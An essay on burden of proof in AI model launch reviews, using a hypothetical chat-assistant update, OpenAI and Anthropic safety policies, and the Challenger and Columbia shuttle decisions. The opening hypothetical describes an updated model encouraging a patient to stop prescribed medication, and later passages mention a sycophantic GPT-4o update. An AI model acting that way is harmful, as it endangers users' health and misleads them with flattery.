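# Objectors made to prove harm before an AI model launch

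## What the burden of proof decides in a launch review

A launch review is the process in which an AI developer decides whether to release a new model or an update to one that people already use. The launch side is the people who propose or favour the release, and an objector is anyone who says it may be unsafe. The two sides often disagree about a question that nobody can settle before the release date, so the developer has to decide without the answer. It can do so by assigning the burden of proof to one side, which then loses if it cannot establish its claim.

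In a hypothetical launch review, a developer is considering an update to a chat assistant, due out on Thursday. The update passed the developer's safety tests, and a small group of users who tried it for five days rated its answers a little higher than the old version's. One tester objects. She held forty conversations with the update in the role of a patient who wants to stop taking a prescribed drug, and in three of them the model encouraged her to stop. The old version did so in one conversation out of forty. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But the safety tests included no conversations of this kind, and the five-day trial recorded ratings, which would be unlikely to reveal that a patient had given up a drug with the model's encouragement. Neither the tester nor the launch side can show whether the update is safe.

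The chair still has to decide by Thursday. Under one possible rule, proof of harm, a launch proceeds unless an objector shows that it is unsafe. Three conversations do not show that, so the update ships. Under the opposite rule, proof of safety, the developer holds a launch unless the launch side shows that the model is safe enough. A few days of good ratings do not show that, so the update waits. The evidence, the people and their opinions are the same in both cases.

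### Burden, standard and default

The idea comes from law. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* gives the Black's Law Dictionary definition, under which the burden determines who loses a lawsuit if nobody has brought evidence on the disputed point, or if the answer is "simply too difficult to find". The second case fits launch reviews well, because reviewers usually have some evidence about a new model but no answer to the disputed question.

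The standard of proof separately sets how strong the evidence must be. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* explains that legal standards range from the "preponderance of the evidence" in civil cases, which roughly means more likely than not, to proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. The default determines whether the launch goes ahead or is held if neither side establishes its claim.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof can change independently. Suppose the chair of the imagined review thinks there is a 30% chance that the update is unsafe. If the objector must show harm to the civil standard, 30% is too low and the update ships. If the objector only has to show a 20% chance of harm, the chair must hold the release. If the burden is on the launch side instead, the chair's 70% confidence that the update is safe meets the civil standard, and the update ships. The chair would hold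 it if the launch side had to meet a higher standard, such as 95%.

So at the civil standard it made no difference who carried the burden. It would have mattered only if the chair had put the chance of harm at exactly 50%, or could form no estimate at all. If whichever side carries the burden must meet a 95% standard, the burden decides every case in which the chance of harm is between 5% and 95%, which includes most of the cases people argue about. A developer that promises to make the launch side show safety therefore commits to little unless it also says how convincing the evidence must be.

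The default is harder to separate from the burden of proof, because whoever needs to overturn the default carries the burden in practice, whatever the policy calls it. Still, the two can differ on paper. A developer may require the launch side to supply evidence of safety, but schedule the release for Thursday unless somebody cancels it. If the evidence arrives late or is inconclusive, the update ships and the requirement has had no effect. A review may also require the objector to show harm to have the update scrapped, and the launch side to show safety to have it released now. In the imagined case both fail, and the developer needs a further rule for what to do in the meantime.

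### Producing evidence and persuading

Courts split the burden of proof into two duties, a distinction that is also useful outside court. The burden of production requires a party to bring enough evidence to give a rational basis for deciding the issue its way, according to New York Courts. If the party does not, the judge can end the matter before the jury weighs it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the facts. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production*, a practitioners' text that draws on Missouri case law, adds that in some proceedings the burden of production can shift to the other party once the first has brought enough evidence.

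The tester in the imagined review has met the first duty but not the second. A sensible person could start to worry after reading her transcripts, though few would consider the matter proved. If reviewers don't distinguish the two duties, they will treat "you have not proved it" as if it meant "you have brought nothing", and her transcripts will have no effect. Keeping the duties separate gives reviewers more options, such as a burden shift, under which a credible objection obliges the launch side to answer before release.

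Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, call the legal concept notoriously complex and ambiguous, and list a third kind alongside production and persuasion, the tactical burden. This is the pressure on a party, partway through an argument, to answer the other side's evidence or risk losing the point. Nobody assigns this burden, which arises from the state of the argument. In a launch review it depends heavily on the standard of proof. If an objector must prove harm to a very high standard, the launch side is under no pressure to answer three worrying transcripts, because it will win without responding.

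Scholars of argument disagree about how far legal rules on the burden of proof apply outside court, and *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) opens with that dispute. Two differences between a court and a launch review matter here. A judge is not one of the parties, whereas the person who decides a launch usually runs the company that wants to launch. And a court mostly rules once, on something that has already happened, while a launch review makes a forecast and can meet again next week with more tests. Because the review can meet again, a hold does less damage than a lost lawsuit, at least when someone knows which test to run.

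### Who takes part and what evidence arrives

The proposal to launch normally comes from the teams that built the model. At OpenAI, staff updating ChatGPT's model test many small training changes separately, combine them into one candidate and propose it for launch, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Objections can come from almost anywhere, including safety staff, people who try the model by hand, and outside specialists whom the developer hires to attack it.

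OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about who makes the launch decision. The policy covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the test reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. Under the policy, the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. An objector who persuades the entire advisory group therefore gains only a recommendation and still has to persuade the chief executive.

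A launch review draws on a few types of evidence. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions that staff run on the model before any user sees it. In expert testing, which people at OpenAI call "vibe checks", experienced staff try the model by hand and report how they think it behaves. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version, and the developer compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The table shows how OpenAI used each type, as it described its process in May 2025.

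| Evidence | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Informed it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Whether the model makes things up or misleads | Mostly tracked progress |
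| Severe-risk checks, for the most advanced models | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Could block, under the Preparedness Framework |
| Expert testing | Whether the model's behaviour feels right to experienced staff | Informed it |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Informed it |

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI pledged to also treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

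Who carries the burden depends largely on whether a test can block the launch or only inform the decision. A blocking test needs a pass mark, set in advance, for a harm that someone foresaw. If an objector's worry matches such a test, she hardly needs to argue, because a failing score holds the launch. If it matches none, she has to persuade the decider against whatever the informing evidence suggests, and offline evaluations and A/B tests mainly measure whether the model is useful and whether people like it. The tester with her three conversations is in this second position, so her safety worry has to compete with measurements of something else.

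### Different rules for different harms

Within one company, then, the rule can change with the kind of harm. For severe harms, OpenAI adopted something close to requiring proof of safety. A model that reaches the level of dangerous capability the policy calls "High" must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and a lack of objections does not count as evidence for those safeguards. The advisory group can express confidence in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

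That duty begins only once someone decides that the model has reached the High level, and that decision has its own burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, if the automated capability tests stayed below their preset marks, the group could conclude that the model was not High and recommend no further action. A doubter at that stage would have had to find a reason for further study. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in California and the European Union, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that the model had reached it, even without direct evidence. In those cases, doubt about whether the model has reached the threshold counts against the launch side. This can decide the whole review, because everything the launch side must prove afterwards depends on that preliminary question.

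The standard can also change while the burden stays on the same side. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The side favoring launch would still have to show that the safeguards suffice, but it might have less to show.

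Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the same worry about competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" that its systems will not cause catastrophe, which puts the burden of proof on the launch side across the industry. But Anthropic declines to bind itself to that standard unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether such arguments are adequate. Outside review would address a weakness in any rule that a company applies to itself. The company decides what counts as "strong" or "sufficient," so a launch side that has to convince only its own chief executive may have a light burden even if the policy sounds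 strict.

### The question the chair asks

Written policies of this kind deal with catastrophe. For ordinary updates, and for harms that no policy names, the wording of the chair's question often decides who has the burden of proof, though nobody has stated a rule. If the chair asks "Why should we not launch?", the objector has to make the case, and the model ships if no one has a good enough answer, whereas "What shows that we can?" puts the burden on the launch side. A chair can ask either question in good faith without noticing this effect. Engineers who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 testified that they noticed only afterwards that the discussion had turned into a demand that they prove the launch unsafe. OpenAI, looking back on the GPT-4o update, recalled its choice, given good test results and some uneasy testers, as "should we withhold deploying this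 update". That wording treats launching as the default and a hold as the step that needs a justification.

The rule about who bears the burden of proof probably stays unspoken because it seldom matters. The evidence usually points clearly one way, and a review reaches the same decision whether it asks for proof of safety or proof of harm. Reviewers have no reason to ask which side loses a tie until one occurs, and by then the release date is usually set. The order of the tests also favors launch. OpenAI ran A/B tests only on candidates that it already believed were likely improvements and that had been through its safety checks, so when a doubt surfaced late, or staff weighed it only at the end, the model already had a record of passed tests.

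Some of OpenAI's more recent language fits a standard under which a model must be shown to be safe enough to launch. In September 2026 the company held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Under that standard, falling short is enough to hold a model back, and no one has to demonstrate an injury. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, the company required a safety review before its own staff could use a model outside research, and another before public release. At each stage it asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach.

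A chair who wants to stay neutral might ask, "Is it safe?" without assigning the burden of proof to either side. If nobody knows, the existing plan goes ahead, and the update scheduled for Thursday ships.

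## The Challenger teleconference of 27 January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster motors, had recommended against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the recommendation about two hours after the discussion began. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, took sworn testimony from both sides. The testimony shows in some detail how the objectors came to believe that they had to prove the launch unsafe.

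According to TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision*, a teaching text for engineering students, 34 people joined the call from three sites. Thiokol's engineers and senior managers were in Utah. Others were at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where Challenger stood on the pad. The objectors were Thiokol's engineers, and the Marshall managers who argued against them were also Thiokol's customer.

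### The joint

Thiokol shipped each booster by rail in segments, which crews in Florida stacked. At each joint, a tongue on the upper segment fitted into a groove on the lower one, and two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick sealed the gap. At ignition, the pressure inside the motor pushed the primary ring against the steel and closed the gap. The same pressure made the casing bulge, which bent the two halves of the joint apart. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, calls this joint rotation. The ring therefore had to seal before the gap grew too wide. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, put the safe period at roughly the first 0.17 seconds. If the ring was slow, hot gas blew past it ("blow-by") and could eat away the rubber ("erosion"). A secondary ring sat behind the first, but it was unreliable once the joint had opened.

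Cold stiffens rubber, and Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast worried him for two main reasons. On the coldest previous flight, 51-C in January 1985, the rings were at a calculated 53°F, and inspectors afterwards found long arcs of jet-black grease between the primary and secondary rings, a sign that a good deal of hot gas had got through. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes.

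Some of the evidence counted against a link between cold and blow-by. Flight 61-A, in October 1985, had blow-by at 75°F, and four motors fired on the ground at 47°F to 52°F had none.

### The recommendation

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall as low as 18°F overnight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, telephoned the forecast to Utah and asked Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, to get involved, because he thought engineers rather than programme managers should make the decision. He later told the commission that he had also asked the engineers to recommend a launch temperature and have a rationale for it, not just answer yes or no. The request was sensible, but it meant that the objectors came to the teleconference with a specific temperature to defend.

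The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Thiokol had faxed about fourteen charts, several of them handwritten, and the pages with the conclusions arrived after the discussion had started. Boisjoly explained his worry about the timing of the seal. When someone asked him to quantify it, he said he couldn't because he had no data, but he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone else brought up the blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had shown much more of it, which he had seen when he inspected the recovered hardware. Asked again for data, he said he had only what was on the charts, and that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more. In his account, *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly recalls that Thiokol's general manager then gave him a scolding look,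 as if to ask why he was telling NASA that.

Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. He argued that nobody had shown a launch to be safe below that temperature, not that the seals would fail at 52°F. He later told the commission's investigators that the engineers did not know how much further below 53°F they could go, and "we were concerned with the unknown". His argument would have been enough to hold the launch if the rule had been to prove it safe.

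### The objections from Marshall

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for Marshall and was at Kennedy that night, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching, given what his engineers had said. Mulloy replied that he thought the pressure at ignition was strong enough to seat even a cold ring, and that if the primary ring was late, the secondary ring would seal before the joint had opened. A leak check during assembly had already pushed the secondary ring into position. He could also point to two tests at 30°F in which rings had sealed in time.

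Mulloy also objected to the timing. NASA's launch commit criteria, its written limits for launching, set a minimum air temperature of 31°F, as Mulloy told the commission, but no minimum joint temperature. He thought Thiokol was inventing a new limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and one that might ground the shuttle for months. He acknowledged that he might have said something like "when do you want me to launch, next April?" but doubted that the words had gone out over the teleconference line.

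Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, remarked that he had understood the motor to be qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. This counted against Thiokol's recommended minimum of 53°F, but the forecast for the morning was well below 40°F too. During the break that followed, McDonald, who was in the same room at Kennedy, told the NASA managers that he could see why they disputed 53°F, but not how they could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then about 55°F. McDonald thought this reading "asinine", because the propellant insulates itself so well that hours at 100 below zero would barely change the average.

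Unlike Boisjoly's objection, McDonald's did not depend on forecasting what the seals would do. If the temperature limit covered the whole motor, the launch was outside it, and anyone who wanted to fly would have had to justify an exception. Once the NASA managers had settled on the narrower reading of the limit, the remaining argument was about whether cold did harm.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director for science and engineering, said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. He later explained that "appalled" referred to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. Another Marshall manager, Judson Lovingood, had advised Reinartz early that evening that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. So the launch side still formally carried the burden of proof, because it needed a recommendation to launch from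 Thiokol and did not have one. Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their recommendation.

### The caucus

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. About ten engineers were in the room in Utah, together with Kilminster, Lund, Calvin Wiggins, who ran the space division, and Jerald Mason, the most senior of them. By Boisjoly's account, Mason began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease and also gave up. He testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, before or after the break.

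Mason testified that they discussed the engineering, and that someone raised a point that had not come across earlier, about tests in which Thiokol had cut pieces out of O-rings. A ring with a cut 0.125 inches deep had still sealed. The managers concluded that the primary ring could stand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that if it did not seal at all, the secondary ring would. But the tests showed how much damage a ring could take once it was in place, and the engineers worried that a cold ring would not get into place in time. The managers were relying on the secondary ring to seal if that happened.

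Boisjoly writes that Mason asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Then Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend the launch, and none of the engineers had a vote. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Mason later explained that they had too little data to quantify the effect of the cold, so the question became one of judgment.

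When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read from a handwritten list that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. McDonald later told the commission that his company had found the influence of temperature inconclusive and "therefore they recommended a launch". That "therefore" makes sense only if launching is the default. Before the break, Thiokol had treated the same lack of data as a reason to wait.

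Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was so upset that he does not remember the question. Steven Goldberg, a law professor whose essay TU Delft reprints, points to Boisjoly's testimony that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's views and then decide. Goldberg argues that Boisjoly saw his job as giving technical advice and left others to decide how much risk to accept. If so, his silence at the end of the call did not mean he had changed his mind about the seals.

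Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the next level up. They discussed ice on the pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that no launch criterion had been violated and that the matter had been resolved at his level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that with this information they would not have launched below 53°F. The people with the final say never had the chance to apply a different standard to the objection, because those at the lower level had decided that it was not proved.

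### What the engineers thought they had to prove

Boisjoly told the commission that one of his colleagues had summed up the meeting best. The colleague had said that the aim was to launch, and that the engineers could stop the launch only by proving "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe. Boisjoly said that an ordinary flight readiness review worked the opposite way. McDonald said the same, and added that he had felt the difference as pressure.

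Lund's testimony is more telling because he changed his vote. Asked why, he said that Thiokol had always had to defend its position that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said that he and the others had started looking for a way to show that the motor would not work, and they "couldn't prove absolutely" that it wouldn't. He told the commission that he realised the roles had switched only several days later, and that he should have noticed at the time.

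In Lund's answer, the burden of proof had shifted, the standard had risen to absolute proof, and the claim itself had changed. On the charts, the engineers had claimed that a launch below 53°F was outside their experience. In the caucus, Lund was trying to show that the motor would fail. Evidence that amply supported the first claim was almost useless for proving the second.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked Boisjoly whether he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman replied that of course he could not find it, because five of the seals had not failed. If Boisjoly had proved that they all would, he would have proved something false. The earlier damage was the engineers' best evidence of danger, but all of it came from flights that had returned safely, in which either the damaged ring or its backup had held.

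Thiokol's computer model of erosion had the same limitation. *The Challenger Accident* points out that the model drew on earlier flights and tests, none of which had ended in catastrophe, so it predictably gave no proof of a hazard. That result had reassured managers at Marshall and Thiokol in 1985. Rare, irreversible harms are generally hard to prove in advance because the record contains only survivals until the first disaster.

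### Whether the burden of proof moved

Marshall's managers denied that anything unusual had happened. Mulloy told the commission that the Thiokol witnesses' account was "at best" possibly misleading. He believed that he had kept to the usual roles and had never asked Thiokol to prove that the O-ring would fail. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like many earlier ones about flight readiness, and that nobody who wanted to speak was kept from doing so. Frank Adams, Mulloy's deputy, said that he had sat through the same sort of questioning thousands of times.

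Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who took part, shared Marshall's view. He said he had thought of the call as very much like a flight readiness review, since they were discussing whether the vehicle was ready to fly in the expected conditions. Hardy thought a reversed burden made little sense, because nobody in his right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the fullest case for this side in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her reading, the engineers met NASA's usual demand that technical claims be supported with numbers. Marshall applied it to everyone, and questioned contractors hard when they said their hardware was ready. Thiokol's engineers had worked under that expectation for years and shared it. Their argument that night rested on the colour of some grease, a few bench tests and their own judgment, and it was weak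 by the norms of their own profession. Vaughan is better known for her account of how NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept damaged seals as normal in the years before the launch, but her reading of the teleconference doesn't depend on that account.

A good deal of the record supports her. The questions put to Boisjoly were ordinary engineering questions, and Mulloy's reply to Thiokol was a technical argument. There is also reason to be careful with the engineers' testimony, since they gave it after seven people had died, and Lund says he saw the reversal only in retrospect.

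Before the launch, two Marshall employees expressed surprise at the positions the two sides had taken that evening. William Riehl, a materials engineer in Alabama, wrote in his notes during the call, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC is Marshall and MTI-Wasatch is Thiokol's Utah plant). At Kennedy, Marshall's resident manager, Cecil Houston, told a Thiokol colleague he was surprised that the roles had been reversed, because Marshall was usually the more conservative of the two. *The Challenger Accident* reports both remarks, although the chapter is mostly sympathetic to Marshall's managers.

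These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Vaughan seems right about how the managers behaved, and Boisjoly and Lund seem right about the effect. Suppose that Marshall did what it always did and demanded hard data from whoever made a claim. In an ordinary review, the contractor claimed that its hardware was ready, so hard questions favoured safety, and if the contractor could not answer them, the launch did not go ahead. On 27 January the contractor claimed that its hardware was not ready, so the same questions tested the case for waiting, and failing to answer them counted in favour of flying. The burden of proof could therefore shift to those who wanted to wait without anyone at Marshall changing his behaviour or intending the shift.

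The evidence for launching also faced less scrutiny. Mulloy said Marshall's managers needed hard data to overturn a rationale for flying that had been in place since the second shuttle launch. Because they had accepted that rationale earlier, no one had to prove it again for 29°F. When the commission later examined the tests at 30°F, the astronaut Sally Ride asked whether the ring had been in an actual joint. Mulloy said that it had not, and that Marshall had used a scaled test device. Another commissioner asked for the lowest temperature at which anyone had tested the ring with its protective putty, and the lowest Mulloy knew of was 40°F. If someone had pressed these questions that night as hard as Boisjoly's critics pressed theirs, the case for launching would have been inconclusive too.

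On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle orbiter, also warned NASA about ice on the launch pad. Its representative, Glaysher, said that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Aldrich testified that he took this as a concern and did not think Rockwell was asking him not to launch. If NASA had required proof of safety, Rockwell's statement would have been enough to stop the launch, but Aldrich was waiting for a stronger objection. He had not been on the call the night before, so the mood of that meeting can't explain his response.

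Thiokol's managers still held a veto, but the commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal, and NASA had recently invited competitors to bid as a second supplier of motors. Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to his thinking. It is hard to say how much the commercial motive mattered. It may have worked together with the burden of proof, since a manager who wants to please a customer will find it easier to drop an objection if he can tell himself that his engineers failed to prove it.

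### The chart that nobody drew

Edward Tufte, who writes about the graphical display of data, believed that the engineers had the proof but failed to present it. He wrote in *Visual Explanations* that none of the charts Thiokol faxed that night plotted temperature against O-ring damage for all the earlier flights. They gave temperatures for only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F, so a reader could reply that blow-by happens in warm weather too. They also left out the flights without damage, which are needed to tell whether damage is more common in the cold. Tufte drew a single scatterplot with a point for each flight. Damage rises steeply as temperature falls, and the forecast for Challenger is far colder than any earlier flight. He claimed that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown such a chart.

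Figures in *The Challenger Accident* show that a simple tally would have revealed a link between cold and problems with the O-rings in the joints between booster segments. Of the 24 earlier flights, 20 had flown at 66°F or above, and 3 of those had O-ring problems. The four colder flights all had problems. If the seven flights with problems were scattered at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because choosing the line between cold and warm after seeing the results can make a pattern look stronger than it is. Even so, the link to cold is much stronger than Hardy's statement to the commission that blow-by occurred "at all temperatures" suggests.

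Boisjoly later answered Tufte, together with the philosopher Wade Robison and two former engineering students. They mainly replied that the engineers lacked the temperature data. Thiokol had calculated O-ring temperatures for only the two flights on its chart. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for data including the air temperatures at all the earlier launches, but he received none of it. Even with the air temperatures, someone would have had to calculate how warm the rings were, which depended on how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. For example, flight 51-C lifted off in 64°F air with its rings at a calculated 53°F.

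They also argued that Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. His vertical axis combined erosion, heating and blow-by into one damage score, but the engineers were afraid of blow-by in particular, because it meant that a ring had not sealed in time. They denied that the engineers had been trying to establish a correlation. The engineers suspected that cold caused blow-by, knew they had not shown it, and argued that under those conditions one should not fly so far outside past experience.

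The reply is persuasive about blame. Nobody can fairly fault Boisjoly for leaving out data he had asked for and not been given. The reply is defending one of its own authors, but the September request fits his testimony that he had been trying for months to get more data. Tufte has more of a point than the reply allows about whether the proof existed. The launch temperatures were on record somewhere, and an organisation that wanted to know whether cold mattered could have assembled them in the year after 51-C. According to NASA's history, nobody at Marshall or Thiokol did the analysis. So someone could have compiled the tally in the autumn of 1985, but the objectors could not get it on the night of 27 January, when they had only an afternoon to prepare. When objectors must prove harm, the launch side has little reason to gather such data beforehand, because it wins if the data are missing.

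### What a full analysis would have shown

Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, later carried out the kind of analysis that Marshall had seemed to want. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) they used only data from before the accident, from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. (The boosters from the remaining flight were lost at sea.) Each flight had six joints between booster segments, each with its own primary O-ring, so the data give the number of damaged rings out of six at each temperature. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability that a ring is damaged at temperature t, the model is

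log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. A negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong statistical evidence that it does. They then estimated the remaining steps from a damaged primary ring to a burn-through, which also requires the secondary ring to fail. For a launch at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. At 60°F it was about 2%.

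Lund had been trying to prove that the motor would not work. An estimated 13% chance of failure would not have helped him, because it implies that Challenger would probably have survived the cold. The estimate would not have met even the civil standard of proof, though professional statisticians produced it with complete data. If Lund understood correctly what he had to prove, nobody could have proved it that night with any chart.

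Hardy professed a standard by which nobody would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. The estimated risk at 31°F was more than six times the risk at 60°F, and on an early call that afternoon Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until midday or later. Nobody could have produced the full estimate before morning, but under Hardy's standard the rough tally of cold and warm flights would probably have been enough to justify waiting, if anyone had brought the temperatures to the teleconference.

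A sceptic at Marshall could still have reasonably rejected the 13% estimate. The coldest flight in the data was at 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest observation, and nobody knew whether the rings would follow it there. The engineers had given that gap in the data as their reason for waiting.

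## Why objectors often cannot produce the proof demanded

Boisjoly went into the Challenger teleconference without the data on cold O-rings that he had been requesting for months. Seventeen years later, during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, a group of NASA engineers knew what evidence they lacked and how to get it, but their managers would not obtain it until the engineers showed there was a danger. The crew was already in orbit, so this was not a launch review, but the managers also demanded proof of harm.

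### The pictures of the wing

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February hot air entered the damaged wing during re-entry and melted its structure from inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven people aboard died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the two weeks between launch and re-entry from e-mails, logs and transcripts.

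The day after launch, analysts reviewing the film noticed the strike, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They had never seen so large a piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. It was the first of three such requests. Two days later Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat shield, e-mailed a manager to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing themselves, but he never got an answer.

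Meanwhile engineers from NASA and its contractors, who became known as the Debris Assessment Team, tried to calculate the damage. For the heat-shield tiles they used a formula called Crater, which earlier engineers had checked against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile.

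The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, for which the engineers had a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. One possible path of the foam hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not get through, although some were uneasy about extending the test data that far.

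The engineers had explained away two alarming results with arguments nobody had tested. They knew the answer depended on exactly where the foam had struck, since some areas, such as the seals around the landing gear doors, were much more vulnerable than others. On 21 January the team agreed to ask for pictures, which might have shown the location, and Rocha e-mailed his own management to request outside help. He warned that without better images the team's answers might range from acceptable to horrible.

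The next morning Hale's inquiry reached the Defense Department, and Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team overseeing the flight, cancelled the inquiry. She had asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures and found nobody who did, but she had not asked the Debris Assessment Team. When the engineers met again, they discussed whether they had a "mandatory need" for the images and concluded that their need was important but that they could not call it mandatory. Most of them could not later tell the investigators what the phrase meant.

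The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw that the engineers were in an impossible position, because they wanted images to assess the damage but needed that assessment to justify the images. The board formally found that programme managers required the engineers to prove that the strike endangered the flight, when the usual duty was to prove that the flight was safe.

Ham had a reason for not wanting the pictures. At a meeting on 21 January she said the strike did not matter for the current flight because there was "not much we can do about it". If that had been true, the pictures would have been of little use. But Don McCormack, the manager she was speaking to, had just told her that engineers were going to work out what could be done if the wing was damaged. The board later described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. Nobody had checked Ham's premise, and nobody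 felt much need to while the engineers had not shown that there was any damage.

The managers also had some reason to think the matter was minor. Rocha had sent his request through his own engineering department rather than through the people running the flight, which made it look less urgent. On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, though the analysis had large uncertainties that received little discussion. But the team had worked without the one piece of evidence that could have led it to find a danger, because the managers had refused to obtain it.

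Taking pictures would not have committed NASA to doing anything else. It should take less evidence to justify a look than to justify changing a flight, but Ham's team in effect applied one standard to both. If the team had kept the two decisions apart, the engineers would not have needed proof of damage to get the pictures that might have provided it. They would have needed only to show that they had a reasonable worry, which they could easily have done. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a piece of the wing's front edge, and it knocked a hole about 16 inches across. Nobody had run such a test in the 22 years that shuttles had flown with foam coming off the tank.

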